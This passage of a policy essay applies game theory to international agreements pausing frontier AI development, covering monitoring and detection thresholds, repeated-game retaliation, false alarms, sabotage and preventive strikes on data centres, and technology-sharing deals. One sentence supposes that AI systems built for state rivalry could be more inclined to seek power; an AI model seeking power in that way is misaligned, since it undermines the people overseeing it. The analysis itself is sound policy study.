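| Control worth 8 instead of 4 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 11 |
| Control worth 3 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 30 |
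| Control worth 2 | 0.4 | No window is enough | Never |
| Two-sided race has a 30% risk instead of 40% | 1.3 | 10.3 | 6 |
| Two-sided race has a 50% risk | 0.7 | 4.9 | 28 |
| Two-sided race has a 60% risk | 0.4 | No window is enough | Never |

The longest-lasting agreements are close to the point where no agreement is possible. When R is only just above S, cooperation is very valuable but the threat to restart is barely credible. If a government were slightly more afraid of the danger, it would no longer respond to defection, and the agreement would lose its only sanction. Negotiators who wanted a long pause would therefore need a more precise estimate than anyone has now of how their rival values control and danger.

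The last supportable date also depends on how evenly a race would divide control. If the leader would end up with 55% of the control instead of half, the follower gains less by avoiding a race, and the date moves up to month 10.8. At 60%, it moves up to month 2.9.

The game also assumes that being overtaken is a strategic defeat. In the simulation, however, a follower that cheats from the first day still doesn't finish first, even if the leader pauses for the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader but then slows down because it has nobody left to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and reaches AI that outperforms top human experts at month 39.6, before the follower does. A temporary lead would be worth as much as T only if it were useful in itself, perhaps for a military or cyber operation. If only finishing first counts, the follower has much less reason to cheat than the model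 implies.

Other omissions, such as false alarms, make the dates too late. If monitors have a 10% chance of wrongly accusing each honest country during the window, and any accusation ends the agreement, honest members gain less from joining and the required chance of detection rises to 39%, as before. The window must then be at least 10.9 months, so cooperation can be supported only until about month 4. With a 1% false alarm rate, it can be supported until month 17 or 18.

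Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium at every date, so the model shows only that cooperation is possible. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, a country is indifferent between complying and cheating even if it is certain that its rival will comply, so the slightest doubt makes it prefer racing. Doubt therefore raises the level of monitoring needed, while reducing what each country will give up for it. If each side is 90% sure that the other will comply, the last date at which an agreement can be supported falls from month 18.9 to between months 13 and 14. If each is only 50% sure, an agreement cannot start.

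Gan also solves the game for one review date at a time and keeps C at 2.5 throughout, which assumes that a pause that can be sustained today will run its full course. But if governments expected cooperation to fail at month 19, complying at month 18 would bring only one more month of pause followed by a race. That is worth much less than 2.5, so cheating would already be more attractive. The same reasoning then applies at month 17, and the pause could unravel well before the calculated date. Repeated reviews could also help, as Gan notes, because governments that expect to keep dealing with each other have more to lose by cheating. They could use each review to lower the cost of monitoring or limit new chips before the window became too short.

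## Can the threat of renewed racing hold an agreement together?

Game theorists model long relationships as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice each round and a player that cheats risks its future gains from cooperation. Suppose each country receives the running example's payoffs every round, although this stretches their meaning, because a country wins or loses control only once. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a government gives to the next round relative to this one. It reflects the government's patience and the chance that there will be a next round.

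The simplest threat is permanent retaliation, or a grim trigger. Both countries comply until one defects, and then both race forever. If each can see what the other did, a defector gains T − C = 0.7 once and loses C − R = 1.5 in every later round. Complying pays at least as much when

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R),

which is 32% in the running example. At δ = 0.9, cheating gains 0.7 and costs 13.5. The fraction equals the minimum detection probability in the one-off game, because in both cases it is the weight that a cheat must put on ending up with R instead of T.

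Repetition can support many outcomes besides permanent compliance. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than it could secure against a hostile rival. In the running example, each side can secure 1.0. The players could therefore sustain a lopsided deal in which A openly races every fourth round while B always complies, since A would average about 2.7 and B about 2.0. Permanent racing can also be sustained, so the theorem does not imply that patient governments will cooperate.

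### What a known last round does

If both governments know the pause will end after ten rounds, both will race in round ten because there is no future cooperation to protect, and cooperation unravels back to round one. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this the chainstore paradox. A pause could unravel in the same way before a foreseeable failure of monitoring. The paradox matters for Plan A because its pause has a scheduled end.

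An end date does less damage to an agreement if the last round is a stag hunt. Benoît and Krishna (1998) derive folk theorems for finite and infinite games from a single model, and their result for finite games requires a final stage in which the players still have something to lose. Suppose that systems become so dangerous by the last round that T falls to 2.0. Both countries would then comply in that round if each trusted the other, and both would race if trust had broken down. A country that cheats one round earlier gains 0.7 but risks losing 1.5 in the last round, so it complies if δ is at least 47%.

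Uncertainty can also help sustain an agreement. Fudenberg and Maskin found that in a long but finite game, a small doubt about the other side's payoffs can restore almost any outcome that an endless game allows.

*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) shows that players can cooperate in a finite game under a different definition of equilibrium, in which a player follows the retaliation strategy with the same probability at every point. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium if (H − 1)(C − R) ≥ 2(T − C), where H is the number of rounds. In the running example, two rounds are enough. But a real government can reconsider its policy just before the last round, when it has the least to gain from keeping its promise.

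### A breakthrough that ends the game

A threat of future racing is useless if the game ends before anyone can carry it out. Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as a one-time event and extend their one-shot model to repeated rounds that end when AGI arrives. In each round, each country chooses the baseline or the accelerated pace. With probability p, AGI does not arrive, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress and play again. With probability 1 − p, it arrives, and they receive the payoffs of the one-shot model. Let vC be a country's interim return when both keep to the baseline pace, vT its return when it accelerates alone, and vR its return when both accelerate.

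In the simpler version, each country fixes its pace until AGI arrives. The wait lasts p/(1 − p) rounds on average, so a country's total is its payoff from AGI plus that many interim returns. Mutual caution is an equilibrium if

((1 − p)/p)((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < vC − vT.

The last bracket on the left is the net temptation to accelerate, which was 6 in the earlier example with a racing edge of 16 and c = 10. The condition divides this temptation by the expected wait in rounds. At p = 0.9 the wait is nine rounds, so the payoff from caution must be at least 0.67 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating alone. At p = 0.5 the wait is one round, and the difference must be at least 6.

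In this version the rival never reacts, so there is no threat. The agreement fails at every p unless caution yields a higher payoff than acceleration in the meantime (vC > vT). That seems unlikely, since a country that accelerates alone should usually have better products to sell.

With permanent retaliation, the condition becomes

(1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(vT − vR) < c + (p/(1 − p))(vC − vR).

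The left side is what a country gains from one round of accelerating alone. It gets the racing edge only if AGI arrives in that round. The right side is the cost of the race that follows, including the shared danger c whenever AGI arrives. If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, the condition reduces to 16(1 − p) < 10, so p must be above 37.5%. The threat can therefore sustain cooperation in what was a prisoner's dilemma if the chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds is below 62.5%.

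Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is possible at a high enough p as long as vC is greater than vR. But racing could easily earn more in the meantime, so the reverse case deserves as much attention. If both racing returns are 6 and vC is 5, cooperation holds only when p is between about 42% and 89%. Below that range, AGI is so far away that governments would have to give up income for too many rounds to avoid a distant danger.

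A round in this model is the time the other side needs to notice a defection and respond. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and interim returns are equal, the threat works with any response time up to 4.4 years. At 50% a year the limit is 17 months, and at 90% it is about five months. Being able to restart quickly therefore has some value. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that members can leave a verification-based agreement suddenly, which may make it look fragile but also lets the other side respond at once to a detected defection.

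### When the defection is hidden

If monitors find a secret acceleration with probability d in each round, the cheat suffers the future loss only if they find it and the game is still going. With equal interim returns, complying pays at least as much when

(1 − p)(T − C) ≤ p × d × (C − R).

In the RAND example, T − C is 6 and C − R is 10, which gives these requirements:

| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round (p) | Interim advantage that caution needs if paces are fixed | Detection needed per round with permanent retaliation |
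|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.67 | 7% |
| 70% | 2.6 | 26% |
| 50% | 6 | 60% |
| 30% | 14 | No detection is enough |

The low 7% requirement favours the agreement because it assumes that acceleration changes who reaches AGI first without bringing AGI any closer. A real sprint would probably bring it closer. If one round of secret sprinting cut p from 90% to 60%, and interim returns were zero, the required chance of detection would rise from 7% to 40%. Gan notes that discounting future payoffs also raises the monitoring needed for deterrence above what the undiscounted formula gives, because a cheat then loses less from being caught late.

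Late retaliation also leaves the cheat with its lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's progress may stay hidden for a fixed lag, until it deploys a system. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are moving at top speed. With the earlier figures for that model (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5), a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the safety threshold, the longest lag at which pacing survives is 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6, 0.27 when it is 0.75, and 0.61 when it is 0.9. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, pacing survives any lag, because the danger alone is enough to restrain the firms.

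### Punishment when nobody has cheated

False alarms make permanent retaliation very harmful. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed this for cartels, whose members promise to limit output but can each gain by secretly producing more. In an earlier model by James Friedman, members responded to suspected cheating by competing forever. Without noise, this threat deterred cheating, so nobody had to carry it out.

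In Green and Porter's model, firms in a cartel see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces but also when demand is weak. They agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price drops below it, they compete for a fixed number of periods and then return to the cartel. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but compete anyway, because a firm that held back while the others competed would only hurt itself, and if low prices stopped leading to price wars, cheating would become profitable.

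In one of their examples, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, which is close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. The cartel's price wars may have sustained it, though an outsider might have taken them as proof that it kept failing.

The same logic gives governments a reason to act on an alarm they believe is false. If both sides treat an alarm as the signal to race, neither gains by holding back alone. Suppose that δ is 0.9 in the running example, and that the chance of an alarm in each round is 50% if a country cheats and 10% if both are honest. Two rounds of racing after each alarm are enough to deter cheating. Honest countries then race in one round out of six, and the agreement is worth the equivalent of 2.28 per round. With permanent retaliation it would be worth only 1.79, because a false alarm would end it after ten rounds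 on average.

Green and Porter also note that a cartel does best by giving up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer and shorter. The counterpart for AI would be a slightly looser capability limit, which would leave each party less to gain by cheating.

Green and Porter assume an industry that is stable over time, but frontier AI is not. A price war leaves the industry much as it was, while a burst of racing leaves both countries closer to AGI. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a two-round punishment carries a 19% chance that it arrives during a race, which a false alarm may have started.

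### What later work added

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, put a general limit on what noisy monitoring can do. In any equilibrium,

gain from deviating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs).

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the evidence. For a simple alarm and a country that had been complying, it equals (d − f)²/(f(1 − f)). The last term captures Green and Porter's result. If honest countries' payoffs never varied, the right side would be zero, and nothing would deter cheating. The limit holds even if a neutral mediator collects all the evidence, so countries can't avoid it by changing who sees which evidence.

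Suppose the countries comply in 80% of rounds and race in 20%. With detection at 50% and false alarms at 10%, the formula requires a δ of at least 38%. If detection falls to 12%, the minimum δ rises to 99.6%. Patience can in principle make up for poor monitoring, but few governments are that patient or would be that sure of a next round.

Punishment is less wasteful if the evidence shows who probably cheated. Green and Porter's firms cannot single out a suspect, so all of them suffer. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that the folk theorem still holds with noisy public evidence if, among other conditions, different players' deviations affect the evidence in distinguishable ways. The accused country could then compensate the other, and neither would have to resume racing. With the alarm rates used above, applied to each country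 separately, a payment of 1.75 per alarm would be enough to deter cheating. Honest countries would pay and receive equal amounts on average, so the agreement would still be worth 2.5 per round to each. Since each country would gain from accusing the other, a neutral body would have to judge the evidence.

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found that when monitoring is noisy and players are patient, releasing accumulated evidence sooner reduces the scope for cooperation. One reason is that pooled evidence is more reliable. Averaging four independent reports, for example, would double the gap between the suspicion scores of honest and cheating countries, measured in standard deviations, so monitors could deter cheating with far fewer false alarms. The drawback is that a cheating country may run its programme four times as long before anyone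 judges the evidence, which may be too long for an AI agreement.

Monitoring can also detect restraint instead of cheating. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a firm that can never resume development once it stops, and whose rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the news travels too slowly, racing forever becomes self-enforcing. Faster news can do harm when each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, because each may prefer to wait for the other to stop first. If the news travels faster still, this problem disappears.

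It also matters whether both sides see the same evidence. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) looks for strategies that stay optimal at every sufficiently high level of patience, which is useful when nobody knows exactly how patient a government or its successor will be. If the players' signals are private and independent, the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both to defect in every round. This is an argument for shared inspection reports over separate national intelligence.

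### Would the two sides forgive each other?

Once inspectors have found a hidden programme, carrying out the threat to race hurts both sides. Racing gives each country 1.0 per round, while returning to the pause would give each 2.5. Both would therefore gain by renegotiating, in this case by agreeing to forget the offence. The credible-restart condition in Gan's model does not rule this out, because it assumes that the cheating country keeps cheating, whereas here that country offers to stop.

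A government has less reason to comply if it expects to be forgiven. If monitors have a 50% chance of finding a violation and the other side forgives half of the violations found, the chance of punishment is 25%. In the RAND example, that is more than enough to deter a violation when p is 90%, but slightly too little when p is 70%.

Green and Porter answer that everyone knows compliance would stop being worthwhile if the firms ignored a low price. This is a good reason not to forgive routinely, but it is less convincing for two governments that face a dangerous race next week and can tell themselves that this case is an exception.

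A different punishment would give the wronged country a reason to enforce it. Suppose the cheat must pause for one round while the other country develops alone, and then both resume the pause. The wronged country gets 3.2 in that round, more than the 2.5 it would get by forgiving at once, and the cheat gets 0.6. If refusing only postpones the penalty, the cheat accepts it when δ is at least 21%. If violations are always found, the penalty deters cheating when δ is at least 37%, slightly above the 32% required with permanent retaliation.

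The pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is similarly forgiving, since a firm that has moved ahead may hold back until its rival catches up, and then both pace together. When progress is visible and the hazard is not too high, this strategy sustains pacing from the safety threshold under exactly the same condition as a threat to race forever.

Both arrangements work only if a country that cheats is willing to wait for its rival. If its hidden programme has already given it a decisive lead, it has no reason to accept a penalty, and its rival can no longer threaten it into accepting one.

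## What if the answer to cheating is sabotage or attack?

A country that has fallen too far behind gains little by restarting its own programme, but it may still be able to stop its rival's. It could corrupt the code, cut the power to a data centre or bomb the building. Katzke and Futerman think a limited strike might look less dangerous to a state than losing its nuclear deterrent. A state would hold back if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or still hoped to win the race. Secrecy therefore protects a cheating country only until its rival becomes suspicious, and the suspicion need not be strong.

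### How much suspicion is enough?

Suppose that A would lose 10 if B completed a hidden programme. Attacking costs A 3, which covers retaliation, lost trade and the risk of a wider war, and an attack always works. If A thinks the chance that B is cheating is p, waiting costs A 10p on average, while attacking costs 3 whether B is cheating or not. Attacking is the better choice when

p > 3/10.

At 30% suspicion, seven out of ten such attacks would hit an innocent country. In the earlier monitoring example, a single alarm raised A's suspicion from 10% to 42%, so one alarm would justify an attack even though B was more likely to be honest than not. A would not be acting carelessly, because by its own figures waiting would be worse. (In the running example, being deceived costs a country at most C − S = 1.9, so the same 30% threshold would apply to an attack that cost 0.57.)

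The threshold depends on what A believes about the attack and its consequences:

| Change | Suspicion needed |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| The attack works only half the time | 60% |
| A would lose 100 instead of 10 | 3% |
| A expects a 50% chance of an equally costly war later anyway | 15% |
| The attack adds a 7% chance of a war that would cost 100 | No suspicion is enough |

Anyone who thinks a hidden lead would be decisive should therefore also expect governments to consider attacking on slight evidence. But the last row favors restraint, because between nuclear powers even a small chance of escalation can outweigh everything else.

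### Hidden programmes

Political scientists have studied this choice mostly for nuclear weapons. A state starts a preventive war to keep a rival from becoming stronger. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state and peace holds. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this, and so may strike without conclusive evidence. The state is tempted only if the investment costs less than the discounted improvement in what it could expect from a war, a condition given in the paper's appendix.

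A small game with the figures above gives the same pattern. Let a secret programme cost B 1 and bring it 5 if A does not stop it. An attack does damage worth 3 to B, guilty or innocent. Monitors never raise a false alarm, and A always attacks if they find a programme, so what remains is how A behaves when they find nothing. In equilibrium:

| Chance that monitors find a programme | B cheats | A attacks after finding nothing | A attacks an innocent B | B cheats successfully |
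|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 80% | 56% | 6% |
| 20% | 35% | 71% | 46% | 8% |
| 40% | 42% | 44% | 26% | 14% |
| 50% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the threat deters B, so A never has to carry it out. In the first row, A attacks most of the time and B still cheats, because honesty would not protect it from attack. Between these extremes, better monitoring makes A more patient. That spares innocent countries but also gives a cheater more chances to succeed, so a modest improvement in monitoring could lead to more successful cheating.

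### Watching and waiting

A government often knows that a rival has a programme but not how far it has progressed. Bas and Coe (2016) model this case in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*. In their model, if there is no deal, the government watches the rival's programme and attacks only when success seems imminent.

Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, sets out an earlier version of the model, written with Muhammet Bas. Two states divide a stake worth 1 in every round. State A already has the weapon and would win a war with probability P0 now, but only with probability P1 once B has the weapon too. War costs them cA and cB per round. B has to clear two technical hurdles, and once it is past the first, it has a chance λ of finishing in each round. With a discount factor of δ, A attacks a programme that it knows to be at this late stage when

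λ × δ/(1 − δ) × [(P0 − P1) − (cA + cB)] > 1 − (P0 − cA).

The left side is A's lasting loss of bargaining power, minus what the two sides save by avoiding war, weighted by the chance that B succeeds soon. The right side is what A gives up now by fighting. A can demand up to the whole stake while B waits for its weapon, because B will accept bad terms now to get better ones later.

Suppose that A's current chance of winning a war, P0, is 80%, δ is 0.9 and war costs each side 0.1. If the weapon would cut A's chance of winning to 40%, A attacks when B's chance of finishing in a given round is above 17%. If it would cut A's chance only to 50%, the threshold rises to 33%. If A would still win 60% of the time, it never attacks, because the shift is no larger than the combined cost of a war. A's decision therefore depends as much on how far a hidden AI programme would shift the military balance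 as on how soon it would finish, and analysts disagree about both.

When A does not know which stage B has reached, it grows more suspicious with each round that passes without news. Suppose B has a 10% chance of clearing each hurdle in each round. Under the formula Bas and Coe derive in their appendix, A's estimate that B is in the late stage rises from 9% after one round without news to 17%, 23%, 29% and then 33% after five. If A attacked once its estimate reached 30%, it would strike in the fifth round, and two times out of three B would still be at the early stage. Earlier, a clean record slightly reassured a government that was unsure whether a hidden programme existed, but here A is sure the programme exists, so a clean record means only that B has had more time.

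This suspicion can level off. If B had a 5% chance of clearing the first hurdle and a 20% chance of clearing the second, A's estimate would never pass 21%, because a programme that had reached the late stage would probably have finished by now and everyone would know. Bas and Coe assume that success becomes public at once, for example through a nuclear test. A country that finished a secret AI system would not have to test it in public, so its rivals would have less reason to be reassured by hearing nothing.

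Coe finds that better monitoring makes mistaken wars less likely but can make either war or proliferation more likely overall. A technically skilled state is less likely to get the weapon, because its rival grows suspicious sooner and attacks earlier. Delaying a programme might therefore help it survive, which is one reason Bas and Coe warn against assuming that policies meant to slow proliferation will reduce it.

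### What governments have done

In June 1946 President Truman wrote a private note about building up a stock of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. He knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build its own bomb but did nothing to stop it, and the Soviets tested one three years later. Bas and Coe (2012) argue in *Arms Diffusion and War* that he failed to act partly because American officials expected the Soviets to take much longer. In their model, war is more likely when a shift in power is large, likely and lasting. But governments can act only on the shift they expect, so they may attack to prevent one that would never have happened or fail to respond to one that is about to happen.

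The same model fits the wars that followed the arrival of firearms in New Zealand in the early nineteenth century. Maori tribes with muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes without them, and Bas and Coe argue that they did so partly to strike before their neighbours could arm. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, but the 2016 paper also finds that the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most encounters between a state seeking the bomb and a possible attacker.

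Attackers also have to know where their targets are. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that strikes on Iraq missed some nuclear sites because the attackers did not know that the sites existed or where they were. A strike on a hidden data centre could fail for the same reason.

Governments would probably be less willing to attack over AI than the nuclear record suggests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and that it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They might reconsider if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed, and the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. But by the time the evidence was that clear, there might be little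 time left to respond.

### Root's sequence of games

Countries can sabotage each other even when neither has broken an agreement. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a series of games, starting with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which defection means sabotage. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

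Sabotage can benefit each country individually and still leave both worse off. Suppose each unit of AI progress is worth 1 to the country that makes it and lowers its rival's payoff by 0.5. Sabotage lowers the saboteur's payoff by 1 but destroys three units of the rival's progress, which raises it by 1.5. The saboteur therefore gains 0.5 whatever the other side does. If both countries sabotage, each also loses three units of its own progress and ends up 2.5 worse off than if neither had.

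Root then adds decisive "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of striking first, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition usually helps cooperation. One possible reason is that leads accumulate. Progress that a saboteur destroys today would have helped its rival in every later round, so repetition can increase the gain from sabotage as well as the threat of retaliation.

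In the last version, dangers such as misuse and loss of control build up over time and threaten both countries. Root finds that this can make cooperation on nonproliferation possible. In the simple payoffs above, however, moderate fear of AI could make sabotage more common before greater fear made it unnecessary. If each unit of either country's progress also lowers both countries' payoffs by 0.5 through added risk, the gain from sabotage rises from 0.5 to 2, because sabotage now removes a danger as well as a competitor. A country loses from its own progress only when the added risk exceeds 1 per unit, and then neither country has a programme worth sabotaging.

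### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people see this mutual vulnerability as a source of stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state would foresee this and not try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because none would survive the retaliation.

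The proposed responses begin with covert sabotage and overt cyberattacks, with physical strikes only as a last resort. For a state that fears for its survival, sabotage would be cheaper and more likely to succeed than a huge investment in a race. Because the threat is directed at a project under way rather than a finished system, a country that held back from AGI could act before there was anything to retaliate against, which answers part of Hunter Ash's objection to deterrence.

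If a covert operation reduced the saboteur's payoff by 0.3 instead of 3, the basic condition would justify it at 3% suspicion. The drawback is that states might then constantly interfere with each other's projects, including harmless ones, and end up in Root's one-shot equilibrium.

Critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's AI progress for the threat to work. Inspectors can count missiles, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI is hard to count and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Governments would also have to agree on where ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance, or one side could cross the other's line without knowing it. *Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM can deter the main players only if they already believe in it, and that in a crisis somebody may be unaware of it.

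The threat may not be credible either. Mazarr thinks it is not, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. *Against racing to AGI* observes that few cyberattacks have done severe and well-aimed damage, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. AI companies may also soon have many AI systems finding and fixing their security flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training its most advanced system there.

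A supporter of MAIM can answer that the ladder has lower rungs for this reason, and that a carefully measured threat need not escalate. But nobody has a reliable way to work out how strong the threat should be. The better defence is that a race also raises the risk of nuclear war, so escalation counts against sabotage only if sabotage is more dangerous than racing. *Against racing to AGI* does not settle which is more dangerous.

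### Would the threat last?

Even if sabotage deterred everyone at first, it would probably not do so for good. Attackers who disable a large data centre cannot destroy the better algorithms that researchers already know. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that algorithms, chips and methods of spreading training across many sites will keep improving until a dangerous project no longer needs one large, visible building. It concludes that deterrence is likely to slow progress at the frontier for a while but not stop it permanently.

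The delay could still help by giving researchers more time to work out how to control advanced systems and governments more time to negotiate. But each state might use the time to build AI for fighting its rivals, and such systems could be more inclined to seek power. *Against racing to AGI* leaves open which effect would be larger, since states would train AI to serve their own interests in any case.

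A country can also rely less on threats by reducing the harm it would suffer if its rival got ahead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever advanced AI brings instead of trying to win the race or hold it back. If such preparations cut A's loss from a hidden programme from 10 to 5, the suspicion needed to justify an attack would rise from 30% to 60%. An honest B would also be safer, and so have reason to welcome A's defences.

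### Can sabotage support an agreement?

MAIM does not require a treaty, but sabotage could also enforce one. It could be especially useful where the threat to restart development fails. In the running example, that threat fails if a two-sided race carries a 60% risk of catastrophe, because R is then 0.4, which is below S. Suppose the wronged country could instead restore the pause by disabling the hidden programme, reducing its own payoff by 0.5. It would get 2.0, so the threat of sabotage would be credible.

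The more damage the threatened sabotage would do, the smaller the share of violations monitors would have to find to deter cheating. If sabotage wiped out the cheat's investment and left it with a payoff of 2.0, they would have to find 58%. If it left the cheat with 1.0, they would have to find 32%, the same as with the threat of a renewed race in the original example. If sabotage worked only half the time, they would have to find 64% with the harsher kind, and the milder kind could not deter cheating even with perfect detection. So the mildest forms of sabotage, which are the least likely to start a war, are also the least useful for enforcement.

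Threats may help produce an agreement in the first place. Bas and Coe find that two sides can reach a deal to stop a nuclear programme only if costly conflict would follow without one. A deal is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, rather than in between. A late deal must offer the arming state more, and the threat behind it is immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects such an offer will refuse an early deal and keep building. By the same logic, a country behind in AI might turn down an early pause because a more advanced programme would win it better terms.

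An agreement would also remove some of the weaknesses of MAIM. Negotiators could specify which systems were forbidden, so that neither side built one by mistake, and a country under suspicion could let inspectors into a building before anyone attacked it. But the threat of attack discourages the openness this requires. A government that declares its data centres gives its rival a list of targets, but if it hides them for protection, it looks as if it is cheating. If both governments relied on sabotage alone, each would have good reason to hide even permitted work, so each would have worse evidence when deciding whether to attack.

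## Can shared technology or a joint project remove the reason to cheat?

Threats of racing or sabotage deter cheating by lowering its expected payoff. A leader could instead make honesty more rewarding, by giving the follower technology for as long as it holds back or by building the advanced system together with it. But a secret cheat may collect the same rewards. Suppose the leader's technology is worth 0.3 to the follower in the running example. If only an honest follower could benefit from it, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 32% to 18%. If a cheat keeps receiving it until caught, T rises along with C and the required chance falls only to 28%.

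### Trading knowledge for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a race in which the leader can share knowledge with the follower in exchange for the follower's restraint. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries a similar trade, help with nuclear energy in return for giving up nuclear weapons.

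In each round, a state that does research loses 1 unit of payoff and has some chance of making a discovery. Any discovery that moves the frontier forward may be the breakthrough that ends the race, but nobody knows in advance how many discoveries away it is. Research also causes accidents, which harm both states whoever is responsible. An ordinary discovery gives its holder a benefit in every later round, but each state gets only half if both have it. After the breakthrough, the winner gains a fixed amount in every round and the loser loses a fixed amount.

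Under the deal, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds one of these older discoveries or the follower resumes research, both race from then on. The leader gains because it is certain to finish first. The follower gets a growing stock of knowledge that the leader has already tested, without doing the research itself. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

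In Stafford and Trager's main example, research yields a discovery in 40% of rounds, and one frontier discovery in ten is the breakthrough. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per round, winning is worth 1 and losing costs 4. Accidents cost each side 0.25 per round for every state doing research, and the discount factor is 0.95. Stafford and Trager report which side defects at each gap, and their formulas give the sizes:

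| Gap (discoveries) | Follower's chance of winning a race | Follower's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 | Follower defects |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | Leader defects |

Stafford and Trager describe a Goldilocks effect, in which a deal where the leader shares knowledge and the follower gives up the race works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A follower one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a leader three discoveries ahead is safe enough to keep its knowledge to itself. The effect depends on how much ordinary AI discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal. If they are worth too much, no gap makes a deal possible.

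### Why higher stakes can help

Higher stakes can make a deal possible in this model. When losing the race lowers a party's payoff by 1 per round instead of 4, the follower would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would refuse at every gap because a race poses little threat to it. Whatever the stakes, there is some gap at which the follower prefers free knowledge to a hopeless race, so the deal depends on whether the leader is willing to share. Higher stakes make the leader willing to share with a follower that is further behind.

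Higher stakes also make a close follower harder to satisfy. If losing reduces a side's payoff by 10 per round, the same formulas give a deal at gaps of 3 and 4 but no longer at 2. The suitable gap therefore depends on the stakes, but two governments cannot easily choose their gap, and they would also have to measure it. Stafford and Trager suggest that a treaty could require the leader to hand over all its research up to a certain date, which would at least avoid the need to count discoveries.

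The deal depends heavily on neither side knowing when the race will end. Every frontier discovery has the same chance of being the last, so there is no known final round from which cooperation could unravel. If that chance were 30% instead of 10%, no gap would support a deal in the main example, because the follower would accept only if it were at least five discoveries behind and the leader would share only if it were at most three ahead. *Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D* (Erkal and Minehart, 2014) studies a similar problem for companies that license intermediate research steps to rivals. Their incentive to share changes as a project matures, with a trade-off between sharpening the rivalry, avoiding duplicated work and finishing sooner. Governments that believed superintelligence was one or two steps away would be in a much worse position to trade than Stafford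 and Trager's states are.

### Would it be simpler to pay?

The leader could pay the follower to stay out of the race while letting it keep its knowledge. A single large payment fails because the follower can take the money and continue its research. Regular payments give the follower a reason to keep its word, but the leader pulls further ahead with every discovery. In the main example, a follower two discoveries behind would win a renewed race 24% of the time, and one ten behind would win about 1%. By then the leader has little reason to keep paying. A follower that expects the payments to stop will resume research while it still has a chance. A leader that expects this will stop paying even sooner, so the deal may never start.

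Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the follower close enough to be a threat. Stafford and Trager find that sharing can succeed where payments fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. In other cases, only payments work. Payments are also more robust to surprises, because a follower that changes its mind after some years of payments is too far behind to pose much of a threat.

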